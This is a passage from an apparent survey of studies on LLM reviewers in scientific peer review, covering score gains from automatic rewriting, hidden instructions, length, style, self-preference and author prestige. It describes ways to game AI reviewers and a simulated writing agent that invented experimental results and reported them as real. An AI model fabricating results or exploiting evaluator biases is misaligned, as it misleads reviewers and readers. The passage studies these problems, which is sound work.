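One objection is that the rewritten papers deserve their higher scores. If the new version explains the method more clearly and answers questions the old one left open, a fair reviewer should prefer it. Baumann and colleagues consider this objection and agree that AI can make manuscripts more readable and correct their grammar.

They reply that their procedure optimises the text for the AI reviewer's preferences, with no human oversight and no new experiments. Authors also take full responsibility for what they submit, and a fully automatic rewrite puts them at risk of accidental plagiarism and misconduct. Even if each paper became clearer, they argue, papers in general would become more alike.

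These are good reasons to dislike the practice, but they don't settle whether the scores are wrong. A paper can become clearer without any new experiment, and a rewrite aimed at a reviewer's preferences may help human readers if the reviewer prefers clear writing. The misconduct argument is strongest for rewrites with invented results, which plainly don't deserve their higher scores. For the others, the dispute is about how much of the gain a competent human reviewer would also have given.

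The LLM reviewers gave each paper a single overall rating, so the researchers could not check whether the gain was confined to clarity. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, by contrast, collected separate scores for clarity and soundness.

Better evidence would come from human experts reviewing the original and the rewritten version without knowing which they had. Hatzel and colleagues call this the best experiment for the purpose but did not run it. Each expert should see only one version of a paper, and someone should check the rewrites against the original data, since reviewers can miss fabrications. If human scores rose as much as the LLM reviewers' did, and the content was intact, the objection would look right. If human scores did not change, the LLM reviewers' extra points would reflect something peculiar to the models.

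A result between the two is likely, and measuring it would take a fairly large study. Suppose that one expert reviews each version and that individual human scores vary around a paper's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a true difference of 0.45 points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would then take about 175 papers, or 350 reviews. Even equal gains from human and model reviewers would not quite prove that the papers had improved, because human reviewers may share some of the models' bias toward polished prose.

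### Convergence of style

Baumann and colleagues tested the claim that rewriting makes papers more alike by comparing embeddings of the abstracts and introductions of different papers. The mean similarity between two papers was 0.497 for the originals and 0.529 for the rewritten versions, a rise of 6.5% and a large effect relative to the spread of the similarities (Cohen's d = 1.02). The researchers report 6,903 pairs, but sixty papers form only 1,770, so the count presumably includes more than one version of some papers. Each paper appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the very large test statistic (t = 84.8) overstates how certain the result is.

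Baumann and colleagues conclude that widespread rewriting would push scientific prose towards whatever style AI reviewers reward, and would discourage unconventional ways of presenting ideas. The claim that styles would converge is well supported, since papers edited by the same few models pick up the same habits. But this would happen whether or not an LLM reviewed the papers afterwards. Showing that reviewing drives the convergence would require evidence that the papers that moved closest to the common style also had the largest gains in review score.

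### Errors that reviewers share

Human peer review is noisy too. In the NeurIPS consistency experiments, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from another set of reviewers. Defenders of automation ask why AI reviewers should have to meet a higher standard. Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread over people with different expertise, so they partly cancel when a committee combines several reviews. Models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, which do not cancel. A rewrite that raises one model's score may therefore raise the scores of all of them, whereas learning what one human reviewer likes tells an author little about the next reviewer.

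Averaging reviews helps less when reviewers' errors are correlated. If each of k reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging four reviews halves the standard deviation of the error. With ρ = 0.5, it reduces the standard deviation by only about 21%, and no number of reviewers can reduce it by more than about 29%.

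Nobody has measured ρ for LLM reviewers directly, because that would require knowing each paper's true quality. Their scores agree with one another far more than those of human reviewers, whose correlation on the same 60 papers was only 0.14, but some of that agreement could reflect real merit. Their reviews are also more alike: when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in reviews of the same paper, the average similarity was 0.835 for AI reviewers and 0.658 for humans.

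Another analysis compared review scores with the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. The average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%, so part of the original gap may come from averaging fewer AI reviews. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would lower the AI figure without making those reviews less accurate.

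The contrast with human reviewers is probably overstated, because people in one field share tastes and training. A prejudice that most reviewers hold, such as favouring famous institutions, survives averaging just as a model's would. The concern about AI reviewers is stronger where a venue uses one model for every paper, because any kind of rewrite that suits that model would then work for every submission.

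### Requirements before deployment

Baumann and colleagues suggest keeping AI in peer review for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding formatting errors or nonexistent references. They set three requirements for wider use.

Conferences should test a system's resistance to both automatic rewriting and hidden instructions before deploying it. A system that fails should not influence acceptance decisions. The paper sets no pass mark, but Hatzel and colleagues' repeated reviews of unedited papers suggest that, to pass, a system should raise scores after cosmetic rewriting no more often than it does when it reviews the same file a second time.

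Tools that look for errors in papers should have proven accuracy and an acceptable rate of false alarms. According to Baumann and colleagues, that rate is as high as 35% in current systems. Authors can tolerate false alarms more easily when checking their own drafts than when reviewers act on the alarms.

Organisers should also publish the prompts, the model versions and how they use the system in the review process, so that outsiders can audit it. Publishing these details could make the system easier to game, which is in tension with the demand for robustness. But secrecy might not protect it much, since all three reviewers in the experiment gave rewritten papers higher scores on average.

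Baumann and colleagues point to two trials as examples of proper evaluation. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from an LLM or with structured help, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP 2026, a conference on natural language processing, shows AI reviews to authors only after the rebuttal period, asks them how accurate the reviews were, and keeps the AI out of the decision. Both trials can show whether AI reviews are useful, but neither is designed to compare the scores of original and rewritten papers.

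## Length and layout

The rewriting experiments described so far kept each paper at roughly its original length, so they could not show whether length affects scores. One reason to suspect it does is that LLM judges, which are models that rate or compare other models' answers, have tended to prefer longer answers.

### LLM judges and longer answers

According to Al-Amodi's *Surface or Substance?* (2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 preferred longer answers even when the extra text did not improve them. They measured this preference at 0.328, where 0 means that length makes no difference. GPT-4 also agreed with people less often when they preferred the shorter answer. By 2024, researchers had published a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge.

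It is unclear whether the preference still holds, because later studies of LLM reviewers cite these findings from 2023 and 2024 without repeating the tests on newer judges. The preference also might not carry over to papers. A judge often compares two answers to the same question, while a reviewer usually scores one paper on its own, and conferences limit the length of the main text.

### Longer papers in 2024

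The best-known evidence about papers, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024), is nearly two years old. Three systems each reviewed 1,000 papers, sorted into six groups by total length. The systems were LLM Review, AgentReview and the reviewing component of The AI Scientist, all running on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. LLM Review returns comments without a score, so the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on human reviews from ICLR 2024 to predict a rating from a review's strengths and weaknesses. On held-out reviews, its ratings averaged 5.16, compared with 5.15 for the human reviewers.

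The share of papers with a positive rating rose steadily with length, most clearly for LLM Review and The AI Scientist. The researchers show the trend in a chart, but their discussion includes no estimate of its size and no significance test. They also do not report whether human reviewers gave the longer papers higher ratings, although ICLR publishes those ratings.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that longer papers may simply contain more detail. This is a serious problem for any conclusion about bias. If a paper's score depends on both its length and its evidence, the slope of score against length is roughly

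b + c × d,

where b is the effect of length itself, c is the effect of evidence on the score, and d is the extra evidence that comes with each unit of length. The slope can be positive even if b is zero.

At ICLR, d is probably well above zero. Qin and colleagues measured the length of submissions to ICLR 2024, the conference Ye and colleagues studied. Within a subject area, the standard deviation of main-text length was about an eighth of the mean. For the full document, including appendices, it was a third or more of the mean in most areas. Papers therefore differ in total length mainly because of their appendices, which often hold proofs and additional experiments that a reviewer should give credit for.

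The findings on tone are stronger because they come from paired comparisons. Ye and colleagues themselves also found that papers cut down to their title, abstract and introduction scored nearly as well as complete ones, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for length.

### Length and complexity of abstracts

A much larger study, Kousha and Thelwall's *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), compared ChatGPT's scores with expert scores for 99,277 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. Expert panels in 34 fields, covering all academic subjects, had rated the articles from 1 to 4. ChatGPT scored them on the same scale from their titles and abstracts alone. The researchers averaged scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, mostly over five requests per model.

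Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word has a grade level of about 16.6, suitable for a university graduate.

The REF's organisers destroyed the scores of individual articles, so the researchers gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. They also had Thelwall's own estimated scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life-science fields. The table shows the rank correlations between grade level and each set of scores.

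| Field | ChatGPT, 500 articles | Thelwall's estimates, 500 articles | ChatGPT, all articles | Departmental averages, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
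| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.177 |

ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with grade level in 23 of the 34 fields and fell in one. The experts' departmental averages rose with grade level in nine fields and fell in six, including philosophy, education and English literature. In engineering, the correlation with grade level was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the experts.

The results for abstract length were less uniform. ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with length in 22 fields, such as history (a correlation of 0.218) and philosophy (0.214), and fell in seven, such as clinical medicine (−0.311) and biological sciences (−0.188). The experts' averages rose with length in three fields and fell in 12. The seven negative correlations show that ChatGPT was not simply rewarding length. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that medical journals' strict word limits and structured abstracts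 may explain the result in clinical medicine.

Part of the difference between ChatGPT and the experts comes from measurement. A departmental average is a poor guide to the score of any one article, and this noise pulls the experts' correlations towards zero. ChatGPT's scores are less noisy because they average many responses to the article itself. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To account for the gap in clinical medicine among the 500 articles (0.329 against 0.124), Thelwall's estimates would have to be only about a seventh as reliable as ChatGPT's scores. Noise also does not reverse the sign of a correlation, so the opposite signs for length in some fields suggest that ChatGPT and the experts responded to it differently.

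These findings don't show that complex wording caused the higher scores, as the researchers say. Grade level depends partly on subject matter, because an abstract about a molecular mechanism needs longer words than one about a patient survey. Kousha and Thelwall also cite earlier work which found that ChatGPT scored tourism research with complex statistics higher and survey research lower.

The controlled experiments on full papers also give little reason to think wording is the cause, since more sophisticated English hardly changed overall scores. Complex wording could still matter more when a model sees only an abstract and has little else to judge. Testing that would require rewriting the REF abstracts at different reading grade levels.

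### Newer models and human ratings

Qin and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on newer models, because they also examined length and the density of figures and tables when they compared model scores with human ratings. They adjusted for, among other things, a prediction of each paper's human rating from its text. For each feature, the table compares the gap between model and human scores in the top third of papers with the gap in the bottom third, in points on the ten-point scale. A positive number means that the model scored papers in the top third more generously, relative to human reviewers, than papers in the bottom third. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

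| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of main text | −0.160* | −0.107* | −0.062 | −0.069 |
| Appendix as a share of the paper | −0.233* | −0.174* | −0.031 | −0.174* |
| Abstract length | −0.030 | −0.015 | −0.048 | −0.084* |
| Sentence length | 0.055 | 0.082* | 0.068 | 0.119* |
| Figures and tables per 1,000 characters | −0.015 | 0.057 | 0.015 | 0.102* |
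| Title length | 0.913* | 0.828* | 0.742* | 0.755* |

Relative to human reviewers, all four models were slightly less generous to papers with long main texts and large appendices. The models may still have favoured long papers, but by less than people did. This is evidence against the idea that replacing human reviewers with these models would give longer papers an advantage. Longer sentences had a small positive association for all four models, which fits the REF results on complexity, but the association was significant for only two.

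The difference for title length, 0.74 to 0.91 points, is several times larger than for any other feature in the table, and it appeared in all four models. A few extra words in a title seem unlikely to cause a difference this large by themselves. Long titles may go with some other property, such as a narrower topic, that models and human reviewers score differently. Changing only the titles of the same papers would be an easy way to test this.

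### A paired test of length

The same approach would work for the length of a whole paper. A language model would write a condensed version of each paper by removing repetition and shortening wordy sentences, and a padded version by restating points and adding transitions. Both would keep every result, table, citation and caveat, and neither could add an explanation that the other lacked. The same LLM reviewer would then score both versions.

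Sub-scores would make the results easier to interpret, as they did for tone, because padding can justifiably change a paper's clarity score but not its soundness score. If one review's score has a standard deviation of half a point, detecting a true difference of 0.1 points four times out of five would take about 400 papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 in their study of tone, so a sample of this size is feasible.

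Changing a paper's length without changing its content is difficult, because repeating a claim gives it more emphasis and shortening a paragraph can remove a qualification. Checking each version against the other would catch some of these changes. Appendices need a separate test, in which the reviewer sees the same main text with and without extra experiments that add little to its claims.

No published study appears to have run the test on full papers. Al-Amodi came closest, unintentionally, in an experiment on numbers in 63 ICLR 2024 abstracts. He replaced numbers with words in 36 of them (for example, "high balanced accuracy" instead of "86.6%") and added accurate numbers to the other 27. GPT-4o mini scored each abstract from 1 to 100. Removing numbers lowered scores by 1.97 points on average, and adding them raised scores by 1.64.

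The added numbers also made those 27 abstracts about 40 words longer. Al-Amodi found that abstracts with more added words did not have larger score gains (a correlation of −0.13) and concluded that length was not responsible. The correlation is weak evidence, because every abstract in the group became longer and a sample of 27 can reliably detect only a fairly strong relationship. The abstracts that lost their numbers provide better evidence, because their scores fell although they became only about two words shorter. But removing the numbers also removed information, so some of the drop may have been fair. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so even this recent thesis provides little evidence about current models.

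Comparing drafts with final versions shows roughly how much scores respond to real revision. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) had four open-weight models score both versions of papers from EMNLP 2025, with author names removed from the final ones. On a five-point scale, the final versions scored 0.12 points higher with gpt-oss-120b and 0.07 higher with Qwen3.5-27B. Scores from two smaller models did not differ significantly between versions. Authors had revised their methods and results more heavily than their introductions and conclusions, so these gains reflect changes in content as well as length. If such revisions add about a tenth of a point, padding alone may add very little, at least for these models.

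### Layout and file format

There is even less evidence on layout. None of the studies here gave a reviewer two layouts of the same paper, one with better tables or clearer headings. Qin and colleagues' result for the density of figures and tables was significant only for GPT-5 mini. It is a correlation and has the same weakness as the results on length.

Lu gave models the drafts of the EMNLP papers as plain text, markdown and JSON. The two Qwen models also received images of the pages, which fully preserve the layout. Equations and tables came out badly in plain text. The format made little difference to the overall score for three of the four models, but gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to papers in JSON.

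Page images did not raise scores much, which is reassuring because an attractive layout would be visible only in the images. Damaged equations and tables also hardly lowered scores. This is less reassuring, because a reviewer that cannot read a paper's results properly should probably be less confident in its judgement. Average scores could also hide larger changes for individual papers.

Format seems to affect how accurately a model reads. The AAAI system at first received only PDFs, but Biswas and colleagues found that it misread equations and tables, so they added a markdown version made with text-recognition software. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, compared markdown from the same kind of software with an automatic conversion of the paper's source code. The conversion broke tables and mathematical notation, and the reviewer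 then misreported numbers. Its reviews scored 0.463 for quality, against 0.575 with the markdown. These scores measure the quality of the reviews, not whether the paper's own score went up or down.

These problems make it hard to compare studies. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) notes that companies probably process uploaded PDFs differently, so two models given the same file may not receive the same text.

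Some systems also remove part of the paper before passing it to the model. The pipeline in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) removes appendices, references and captions, and cuts papers to 30,000 characters, or roughly 4,500 words. A longer appendix would therefore have no effect on the score, and padding the introduction could lower it by pushing the experiments past the cut-off.

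## Machine-written papers against human-written papers

The experiments described so far started from papers written by people. A generated paper, one written wholly or mainly by a language model, may have machine-like wording throughout. If such wording raises LLM reviewers' scores, generated papers should benefit most. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether they do. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference and found that LLM reviewers gave machine-written papers higher scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 real paper-review pairs and found that an apparent preference for machine-written papers mostly disappeared on closer analysis.

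### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and extracted their keywords. For each set of keywords, a writing agent searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in the ICLR format. Running the experiments would have taken too long at this scale, so the agent predicted the results and reported them as if they were real.

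The reviewing agent simulated a full review process, using DeepSeek models for every role. Three simulated reviewers scored the paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and a simulated area chair added a seventh score. The agent accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more. On 100 real ICLR 2025 submissions, its decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time. This test was easier than real reviewing because the sample had no borderline papers, only rejected papers with human scores of 1–4 and accepted papers with human scores of 6–9.

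| | Human-written papers | Machine-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Pairs won (same keywords) | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The other 8% of pairs tied. A gap of 0.28 points produced a 29-percentage-point difference in acceptance because most scores were close to the threshold. Even the rejected human papers that went on to a second round had averaged 5.66.

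Rejected papers could be revised in response to their reviews and resubmitted up to five times. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written ones. All the machine-written papers were accepted by the third round, but 5% of the human-written papers were never accepted. Some of the rise in scores probably came from better papers, since human checkers judged that the revisions had made progress on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix. But some may have been chance, because papers picked for their low scores tend to score higher when reviewed again, and the researchers did not resubmit unrevised papers for comparison.

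### What human judges preferred

To test whether the machine-written papers were better, the researchers chose the 15 pairs in which the reviewing agent had most favoured them (average scores of 6.5 against 5.68). Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of whom co-authored the study, judged the pairs without knowing who wrote which paper, with two people judging each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%.

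These percentages come from 30 judgements, of which 17 favoured the human-written paper, 10 favoured the machine-written one and three were ties. If the judges had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The result is weak evidence that people prefer human-written papers, but better evidence that they did not share the preference of the agent, which had scored the machine-written paper higher in all 15 pairs.

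Choosing the most extreme pairs probably exaggerated the disagreement. A large score gap can come partly from chance, so the agent was more likely to be wrong about these pairs than about the other 85. On the other hand, the researchers removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers to hide their origin, which may have lost those papers some votes. Neither the judges nor the agent could tell from the text that the machine-written papers reported experiments nobody had run.

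### Machine-like style and critical statements

Li, Gu and colleagues propose two explanations for the agent's preferences. One is that it prefers machine-like style. The machine-written papers were shorter (about 4,600 words against 5,500) and had shorter sentences but longer words. They also repeated words less, with 43% of their words distinct, compared with 26% in the human-written papers. Shorter texts naturally repeat fewer words, but the difference in length is too small to explain most of this gap.

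Across all 200 papers, scores rose with vocabulary diversity (a correlation of 0.28) and reading grade level (0.19), and fell with length (−0.19). These correlations are hard to interpret because the machine-written papers had both higher scores and a different style. Any feature that distinguished the two groups would correlate with scores, whether or not the reviewer responded to it.

A polishing experiment provides better evidence. A language model rephrased human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase almost as large as the gap between human-written and machine-written papers. However, the polished papers had started below the average of all 100 human-written papers, so part of the increase may again be chance. More sophisticated English also had almost no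 effect in the paired experiments, so something other than fluency may be responsible.

The other proposed explanation is that the reviewer is averse to critical statements, meaning discussion of things such as bias, risk, attacks and failures. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts had lower scores, but machine-written papers with more of them had higher scores. The machine-written abstracts stayed positive in tone however many negative words they contained, so the researchers suggest that the reviewer penalises negative framing more than the topic itself. In an invented example, "existing methods fail on rare languages" might score worse than "our method closes the gap on rare languages".

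The evidence for this explanation is weaker. The keyword list includes ordinary technical terms such as "sparsity" and "sensitivity". Papers about risks and failures also often test existing systems instead of proposing new ones, and a reviewer might score them lower for that. They may also hedge more, and the hedging penalty that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found could then produce some of the same pattern.

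The researchers also point out that human reviewers valued the papers the agent kept rejecting. But those papers scored about 5 out of 10 at ICLR, just below its acceptance threshold, and the conference accepted only one. Comparing two versions of the same findings, one framed as a warning and the other as progress, would test the idea more directly.

### Self-preference

LLM reviewers might also favour machine-written papers because these resemble their own writing, which would be a form of self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave an early demonstration of self-preference with summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people, without being told who had written them.

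The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, so they compared the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If the judges agreed, the two figures would add up to 100%, but these add up to 130%. The real totals also exceeded 100%. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

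Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to recognise their own text, and found that models better at recognising it favoured it more. This suggests recognition causes the preference, though they note that a correlation does not prove it. A simpler possibility is that a model writes the kind of summary it considers good, and so rates it highly.

The later paper *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated bias from justified preference by using mathematics, coding and factual questions, whose answers can be checked. Strong models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. In the few cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it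 still chose its own 86% of the time.

Even this does not prove self-preference, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with a similarly poor one from another model and measuring how much less the judge favoured it. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

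Some models still favoured themselves. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rated its own wrong answers 54% likely to be better on average, 20 points higher than it rated other models' wrong answers, although this rests on only 20 problems. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary test, GPT-4 instead favoured its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than it favoured other models' inferior ones.

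This control is of limited use for understanding peer review because it compares a judge's own text with text from other models. A general preference for machine-written text over human text would affect both sides equally and cancel out, but that is the preference that would matter at a conference.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written and machine-written abstracts for 100 scientific papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a new abstract for each paper from its full text, at roughly the original length. Various models then saw the original and new abstracts and chose which paper to include in a literature review. The table shows how often each model chose the paper with the GPT-4 abstract.

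| Model making the choice | Share choosing the GPT-4 abstract |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 82% |
| Llama-3-70B | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 52% |

The preference for GPT-4's abstracts extended to models from other developers, some of which favoured them more than GPT-4 did. Human research assistants also preferred them, choosing them in 167 of the 255 cases (65%) where they had a preference. The models' preference was only somewhat stronger, and Laurito and colleagues call the result for papers inconclusive because the GPT-4 abstracts may have been better. For product descriptions, people mostly preferred human writing, while the models mostly preferred GPT-4's.

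The simulated conference fits the same pattern. A DeepSeek model wrote the papers, but GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also scored them above the human-written ones on three topics, by 0.18 and 0.35 points. Self-recognition can't easily explain this. Reviewers may also have a narrower preference for text from their own model family, which could explain why GPT reviewers raised their scores more than Claude did for papers that GPT models had rewritten. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

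### Real papers and real reviews

Sharma and colleagues studied what happened when authors and reviewers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML used LLMs. They estimated the share of LLM-written text in each paper and review from its word frequencies, and counted anything above 15% as LLM-assisted. By this measure, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were LLM-assisted. The method relies on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it probably misses some text from other models.

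Their analysis began with average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025:

| | Reviews without LLM assistance | LLM-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers without LLM assistance | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave all papers higher scores than unassisted reviews did, and the gap was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this difference. It looks like favouritism, but a difference in quality between the two groups of papers could also explain it.

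Suppose, for example, that LLM-assisted reviewers score weak papers one point higher than other reviewers do, give strong papers the same scores, and ignore who wrote them. Suppose also that weak papers more often have LLM-assisted authors.

| Papers | Number | Rating without LLM assistance | Rating with LLM assistance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, human-written | 30 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Weak, LLM-assisted | 70 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
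| Strong, human-written | 70 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Strong, LLM-assisted | 30 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| All human-written | 100 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| All LLM-assisted | 100 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |

The last two rows suggest that the reviewers favour LLM-assisted papers by 0.4 points. The first four show no favouritism at all.

Both conditions held in the real data. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper to measure its quality and compared the remaining reviews. LLM-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous to papers that the set-aside review had rated 3 or lower, but not to strong papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weak papers and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

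They also compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had received reviews both with and without LLM assistance. This removes any difference between the papers that got LLM-assisted reviews and those that did not. The extra kindness fell from 0.38 to 0.10 points (p = 0.058). When they split these papers by quality, the differences in the four groups were 0.04, 0.08, −0.09 and 0.37, and none was statistically significant.

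Leniency towards weak papers probably explains only part of the original 0.38-point gap. About 52% of the LLM-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 27% of the others. If LLM-assisted reviews added 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, they would appear to favor LLM-assisted papers by about 0.11 points. This matches the gap that remained when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. The rest of the original gap disappeared in that comparison, so it probably came from other differences between papers.

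The researchers also found no significant extra leniency among accepted papers (0.13 points, p = 0.30). This check is weaker because ratings help decide which papers are accepted, so looking only at accepted papers leaves out most of those with low ratings, where the two kinds of review differ.

Some signs of favouritism remain. An analysis of different papers of similar quality found significant extra leniency of about 0.5 points for mid-range papers, and a smaller significant effect at NeurIPS 2025. The same-paper comparisons by quality also included few LLM-assisted papers, between 29 and 173 per group. If the gap between the two kinds of review varies across papers with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the estimate for a group of 66 papers is uncertain by about 0.36 points either way, so these comparisons could easily miss a bias as large as the 0.28 points in the simulated conference.

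### Rating compression

A person who uses an LLM to write a review can still choose the rating, so Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers on its own. It rated almost all of them between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. This clustering of scores, called rating compression, makes it hard to tell good papers from bad ones. Because these ratings are above ICLR's acceptance threshold, GPT-4o would have recommended accepting many papers that human reviewers rejected.

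An LLM reviewer can appear to favour LLM-assisted papers simply because its scores vary less than human scores. GPT-4o's ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and by 1.62 for the others, a significant difference of 0.63. But ICLR 2025 reviewers who did not use LLMs rated LLM-assisted papers about 0.90 points below other papers, so a reviewer who gave every paper the same score would exceed the human ratings by about 0.90 points more for LLM-assisted papers than for the others. If the sampled papers were typical, GPT-4o rated the LLM-assisted ones about 0.3 points lower than the others.

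Score compression also makes small biases matter more, because when most papers have nearly the same score, a slight preference for a certain style can change their ranking. Similarly, a gap of 0.28 points sharply changed the acceptance rate in the simulated conference.

GPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that newer models also avoid scores at the ends of the scale.

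The model can also be strict. When GPT-4o acted as area chair and decided on 230 ICLR papers from their existing reviews, it accepted only 19%, while ICLR had accepted 47%. ICLR had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o did. Given the same review scores, human area chairs who used LLMs to write their decisions were slightly more likely to accept a paper than those who did not, so they were evidently not just following the model's recommendation.

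### Whether the two results conflict

Li, Gu and colleagues asked whether an LLM reviewer scores machine-written papers above human-written ones, while Sharma and colleagues asked whether LLM-assisted reviews are kinder than other reviews to LLM-assisted papers in particular. The real LLM-assisted papers scored lower on average with both kinds of reviewer.

The two studies also used different kinds of papers. In the simulation, a model wrote every word and invented the results, with no limit on how tidy or favourable they could be. The conference papers mostly came from people who had done the research and used an LLM for some of the writing. The real reviews reflected both human judgement and the model's. Neither study can therefore confirm or refute the other.

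Rating compression may explain part of the simulated result, because it would raise the scores of weak generated papers towards those of good human ones. But compression alone would not raise them above the human papers, and the simulation cannot show whether the style or the invented results did so. The polishing experiment suggests that style was at least part of the cause.

A better test would give a model the real methods, data and results of human-written papers and have it write new papers from them. LLM reviewers and human experts would then score both versions. This would extend the experiment with abstracts to full papers, keep invented results out, and show whether people share the models' preference.

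ICML 2026 asked authors and reviewers to choose between conservative and permissive rules on LLM use, and matched them accordingly. Sharma and colleagues warn that this matching could lead to more weak LLM-assisted papers being accepted, even without favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers, because LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers.

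## Author names, institutions and other signs of standing

Most of the experiments so far removed the authors' names before a model read the paper. ICLR does the same for its human reviewers under double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. In single-blind review, which many journals use, reviewers see who wrote the paper. An LLM reviewer given a published article or a preprint usually sees the names too. Researchers can test whether the names matter by changing only the author line of a paper.

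### One paper under sixteen institutions

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), whose first author also led the study of confident wording, ran this test on nine models in *Justice in Judgment*. They took 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, six accepted and six rejected from each of 21 subject areas, and put an invented author and a real institution between the title and the abstract. Eight of the institutions, including MIT, Tsinghua and ETH Zurich, rank high in international league tables. The other eight, including Savannah State University in the United States, the University of Lagos and the University of Rostock, rank lower. Every model rated each paper under all sixteen institutions, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The researchers compared each rating under a higher-ranked institution with each rating under a lower-ranked one.

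They measured the ratings in two ways. The hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it always picks its most probable next word. The soft rating uses the probability that the model assigned to every possible rating after writing its comments:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

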